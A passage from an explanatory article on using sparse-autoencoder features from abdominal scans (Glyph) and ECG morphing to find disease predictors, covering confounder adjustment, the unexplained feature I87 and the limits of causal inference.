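| A community hospital | 17,224 | 74.3% |
| Mayo Clinic (no laboratory features) | 6,085 | 54.7% |

Some already known medical links served as positive controls for the search. A feature for cirrhosis predicted later liver cancer in all four groups of patients, and one for waste products in the blood predicted kidney dialysis. But features for abnormal cholesterol were not major predictors of heart disease, although cholesterol is an established cause of it. Holland and colleagues suggest that many of these patients were taking statins. If so, treatment had hidden a real cause, and a researcher who trusted the search over medical knowledge would have drawn the wrong conclusion about cholesterol.

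The researchers also compared the features with 411 published markers for 21 of the diagnoses. Adding ten features per diagnosis to the published markers raised the average AUC on new patients from 0.749 to 0.774. The gain was larger for sepsis (0.673 to 0.706) and absent for dementia. Some advantage was unsurprising, because the ten features came from a pool of thousands, while the published research supplied only about 20 usable markers per diagnosis. Still, nearly half of the imaging features that predicted disease described something radiologists did not consistently mention in their reports.

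An imaging feature called I87 predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, and 93 of those associations replicated at the community hospital, but nobody knows what it represents. It is more common in people who have had their gallbladder removed, but this does not seem to explain the associations. After masking parts of 15 scans to see where it came from, the researchers called it an "uncharacterized hepatobiliary pattern", meaning that it involves the liver and bile ducts. All the replications used the same trained dictionary. The features of sparse autoencoders often change with the random starting weights, so a useful next test would be to train a new dictionary and check whether I87 reappears.

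### Adjusting for other conditions

Cirrhosis can cause both fluid in the abdomen and liver cancer, so the fluid may predict the cancer without contributing to it. Holland and colleagues therefore fitted the model

log odds of the diagnosis = θT + r(W)

where T is the strength of the feature being tested and W contains the possible confounders. The function r can take almost any shape, so the adjustment doesn't assume that confounders act in straight lines. If θ is still above zero, the feature predicts the diagnosis even among patients with similar values of W.

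W contained age, sex, race, body mass index, smoking and alcohol use, plus up to ten other features that strongly predicted the same diagnosis. After controlling for W, only 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (26.8%) remained at the original hospital. Abdominal fluid lost 54 of its 68 associations, as expected for a general sign of serious illness, whereas cirrhosis kept six of its nine associations with liver disease. The diagnosis code I87 kept 52 of its 96 associations.

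The result depends heavily on which features go into W. The researchers excluded any feature whose correlation with the tested one was 0.35 or more, because such a feature might be a consequence or another version of the tested one. They chose this limit by inspection, and it can exclude a true confounder. For example, an enlarged spleen still predicted liver cancer after the automatic adjustment, but the limit had excluded underlying liver disease, which correlated with the spleen feature at 0.46. When the researchers added cirrhosis and other liver findings back to W, the association weakened.

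The data also have problems. Everyone in the study had needed an abdominal scan. Some diagnoses that appear new may be old ones that a doctor entered late. The analysis counted repeated scans of one patient as independent, which makes the p-values too small.

### What the two methods can show about causes

| Claim | Generative morphing of ECGs | Glyph |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the feature changes the model's risk score | Shown for whole sets of changes, not for the slur alone | Not tested by altering scans |
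| People with the feature have the outcome more often | Shown by measuring the slur separately | Shown, mostly in several hospitals |
| Other measured factors do not explain this | Tested against standard ECG measurements | Tested against up to 16 factors |
| People can recognise the feature | Yes, on the tracing | Often, but not I87 |
| The feature causes the outcome | Not shown | Not shown |

Morphing experiments on the network, not on patients. It shows what raises the predicted risk, which may be a harmless by-product of heart disease rather than a cause. Glyph's adjustment concerns real patients, but it can remove only the influence of factors that were measured and included. Glyph's great advantage is its breadth, which lets a researcher see at once whether a sign predicts one disease or nearly all of them.

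The slur has also led to the hypothesis that scarring of the heart muscle could disrupt the electrical signal. Scientific American reports that MRI scans of some high-risk patients showed faint, widespread scarring, but Obermeyer calls the link preliminary because no biopsies have confirmed it. If scarring causes both the slur and the fatal rhythm, the slur itself does no harm, and a treatment that changed only the tracing would not prevent deaths.

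A sign can help doctors choose which patients to treat even if it is not a cause. To test this, researchers could randomly assign defibrillators among people with a high-risk ECG and a normal LVEF. The result would be useful even if the scarring hypothesis were wrong. A drug against scarring would need causal evidence, starting with biopsies. I87 is further from either use because radiologists would first have to work out what it is.
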